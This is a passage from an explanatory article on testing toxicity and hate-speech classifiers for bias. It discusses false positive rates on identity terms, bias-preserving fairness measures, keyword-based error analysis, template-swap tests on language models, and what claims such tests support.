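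| | Containing "gay" | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 28 | 8 |
| Toxic but missed | 7 | 2 |
| Harmless but flagged | 7 | 2 |
| Total flagged | 28 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 7 ÷ 72 = 9.7% | 2 ÷ 92 = 2.2% |

The gap between the two sets is 20 points by label and by prediction, so there is no amplification. Yet a harmless comment is more than four times as likely to be flagged if it contains "gay". In general, if p is a group's labelled class rate and m is the share of toxic texts that the model misses, keeping the class rate unchanged requires

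false positive rate = m × p ÷ (1 − p)

When two groups have different values of p, an imperfect model cannot both keep their class rates unchanged and have equal error rates for them. Equal error rates would shrink the gap, as they did for the cruder classifier in the six-term example. The tester has to decide whether unchanged class rates or equal error rates matter more. Even if a website deletes the right number of comments overall, that does little for someone whose harmless comment it deleted.

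COMPAS also has a problem with its labels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that analyses of the tool used rearrest within two years as the "truth". Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

Matching past data can be unfair even when it is the whole purpose of a system. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) gives the example of the algorithm that set school-leaving grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It fitted each school's grades to the school's earlier results, so excellent pupils at schools with poor past results received lower grades than they deserved. After a public outcry, the authorities used teachers' predictions instead.

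Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier always satisfies it. They count 13 such measures among 20 in a 2018 review. A frequent-term comparison on held-out texts is also bias preserving, because a perfect classifier would score 1. Wachter and colleagues argue that under European Union non-discrimination law, an organisation that relies on such a measure may have to justify the inequality already in its data.

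The alternative, requiring equal rates of decisions for all groups, is also risky. Wachter and colleagues warn that lending to every group at the same rate could bankrupt borrowers whose low pay reflects past discrimination. If a moderation system had to flag the same share of comments about every group, it might leave up abuse of the groups that are abused most.

### The case for comparing predictions with labels

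Measuring amplification does not conflict with accuracy. A perfect classifier amplifies nothing, but whenever the true rates differ, it fails a test that requires equal flagging rates. The tester also doesn't need to decide what the ideal rate is, such as how many comments about Muslims ought to be toxic, because the labels provide the reference.

Another advantage of measuring amplification is that it shows whether a model strengthens or weakens an association. *Directional Bias Amplification* describes a hypothetical set of pictures in which 75% of the women are painting. A model that detects painting in 65% of the women's pictures could be as accurate as one that detects it in 85%. The difference in accuracy between women and men would then be the same for both models, although the first weakens the association between women and painting and the second strengthens it.

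Finally, comparing labels and predictions for the same texts can separate a fault in the model from a fault in the data.

These advantages depend on having labels that are known to be true. The researchers suggest detecting automated social media accounts as a suitable case. An account either is automated or is not, and a detector might be biased against names from certain regions. Toxicity is less suitable because people disagree about what counts as toxic.

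A comparison of term ranks keeps only some of the benefits. It needs no ideal rate, and a perfectly accurate classifier scores 1, but many inaccurate ones do too, so a high score does not show that the model is free of faults. The comparison also does not show the direction of a change, since the correlation can fall whether a term moves up or down. It can distinguish a fault in the model from one in the data only when the score is low, both lists come from the same held-out texts, and the terms' counts are far enough apart that a few errors would not reorder them. In that case the model's errors have changed the order, though perhaps by weakening an association.

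### Terms and people

An identity term is a weak proxy for a group of people. A comment containing "gay" may be written by a gay man, describe a gay character in a film, or insult a stranger. If a model flags more comments of the first kind and fewer of the last, the total flagged for "gay" may not change.

People can also write in a recognisable dialect without naming any group. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that a widely used toxicity model gave text in African American English scores 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in Standard American English. In the sentence "I saw his ass at the store yesterday", "his ass" can mean "him" in African American English. A term list would count this use of "ass" together with its use in insults.

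Terms are more useful for finding errors. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, examined a model that Twitter used to avoid recommending mildly abusive tweets to people who did not follow the people who wrote them. They wanted to avoid collecting or guessing users' race or sexuality, so they started from the model's mistakes. They used annotated tweets to train a second, simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was a false positive of the first model. Then they read the 350 words, out of 6,313, that contributed most to that prediction.

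Many of the words were identity terms that a tester might have chosen in advance, such as "gay" and "muslim". But the list also included slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, words such as "racist" that people may use when objecting to abuse, the names of countries, and swear words that can be used just for emphasis.

Yee and colleagues used later tweets to estimate, for each word they had chosen to study further, the chance that a harmless tweet containing the word would score lower than an abusive tweet without it. This chance differed by 32 percentage points between the best and worst words. The team then added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing these words to the training data, and the difference fell to 26 points. Results improved for some words and got worse for others, and the team could not find out why. Overall performance dropped slightly.

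This method has two advantages over a frequent-term comparison. It selects words because they are linked to errors and then measures the errors for each word. It also ignores any word that appears in more than 5% of tweets, so the most common words cannot dominate the results.

However, the comparison relies on the same labels, and Yee and colleagues think their annotations were probably biased in some way. They also warn that the method finds the most widespread problems and can overlook serious ones in small communities.

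### Tests with fixed wording

Real comments about different groups also differ in subject and tone, so it is hard to tell how much the group itself affects a prediction. Wang and Song avoided this problem by changing only the group in 421 templates from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors. The seven groups included women, Muslims and disabled people.

All four language models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the whole collection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences a model flags and the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag. But changing the group named in a hateful template sometimes changed whether the model flagged it. This happened with 0.9% of the 325 hateful templates for the most consistent model, 2.2% and 6.2% for the next two, and 10.5% for the least consistent.

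The models' explanations suggest why they missed more hateful statements about women. The least consistent model, Hy4 Preview, described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence hate speech when it was about trans people. Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The models still missed more statements about women, and the small improvements were not statistically significant. The definition did not list immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss more hateful statements about immigrants. The gap between its miss rates for immigrants and for other groups rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

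A frequent-term comparison of the group names would not produce a score on these templates. Every group appears in the same number of hateful sentences, so all the names tie in the labelled list and the formula for Spearman's rho divides by zero.

Swapping groups has limits too. The templates are simpler than real posts, and Wang and Song had to leave out language that has no equivalent for other groups, such as reclaimed slurs. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless HateCheck sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of the 13 errors. Although the swap test excludes these sentences, a website that removes a harmless post because it contains a reclaimed slur still harms the person who wrote it.

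A model can also become fairer on swapped sentences but less fair on real ones. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Civil Comments plus copies of comments with the group changed. The average change in the model's probability when they swapped Black and white identity terms fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But on the original comments, the gap in false positive rates between the two groups rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the gap in missed abuse rose from about 10 to 18 points.

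### What a tester can claim

A proper report of a frequent-term comparison might read: "Among 5,000 held-out comments, the 50 most frequent terms came in nearly the same order in the comments labelled toxic and in those the model flagged. Spearman's rho was 0.97, compared with 0.80 for random flagging." (The numbers are invented.) The report should also give the number of comments in each class and explain how the tester chose the terms and handled ties.

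Such a result supports the claim that the flagged comments have roughly the same common vocabulary as the labelled ones. It does not justify calling the model "fair" or "unbiased", or claiming that it "does not amplify bias". Those claims require other checks:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the model strengthen the link between a term and the class? | Change in class rate for each identity term, with an error margin |
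| Who bears the errors? | False positive and true positive rates for each term and, where possible, each dialect |
| Does naming a different group change the verdict? | Sentences with fixed wording |
| Is the sample fair? | A record of how the texts were collected, and a test on randomly chosen ones |
| Are the labels fair? | New labels for some of the texts from people who know the dialect or belong to the group |
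| What harm do errors cause? | A review of what happens to flagged and missed texts |

Class rates and error rates take almost no extra work to compute once the held-out texts have labels. New labels are expensive, but without them a tester cannot tell an accurate model from one that has learned its annotators' mistakes. It is best to keep each annotator's judgments and not just the majority vote, because disagreement about a group can be an early sign that the classifier will make more errors on texts that mention that group.
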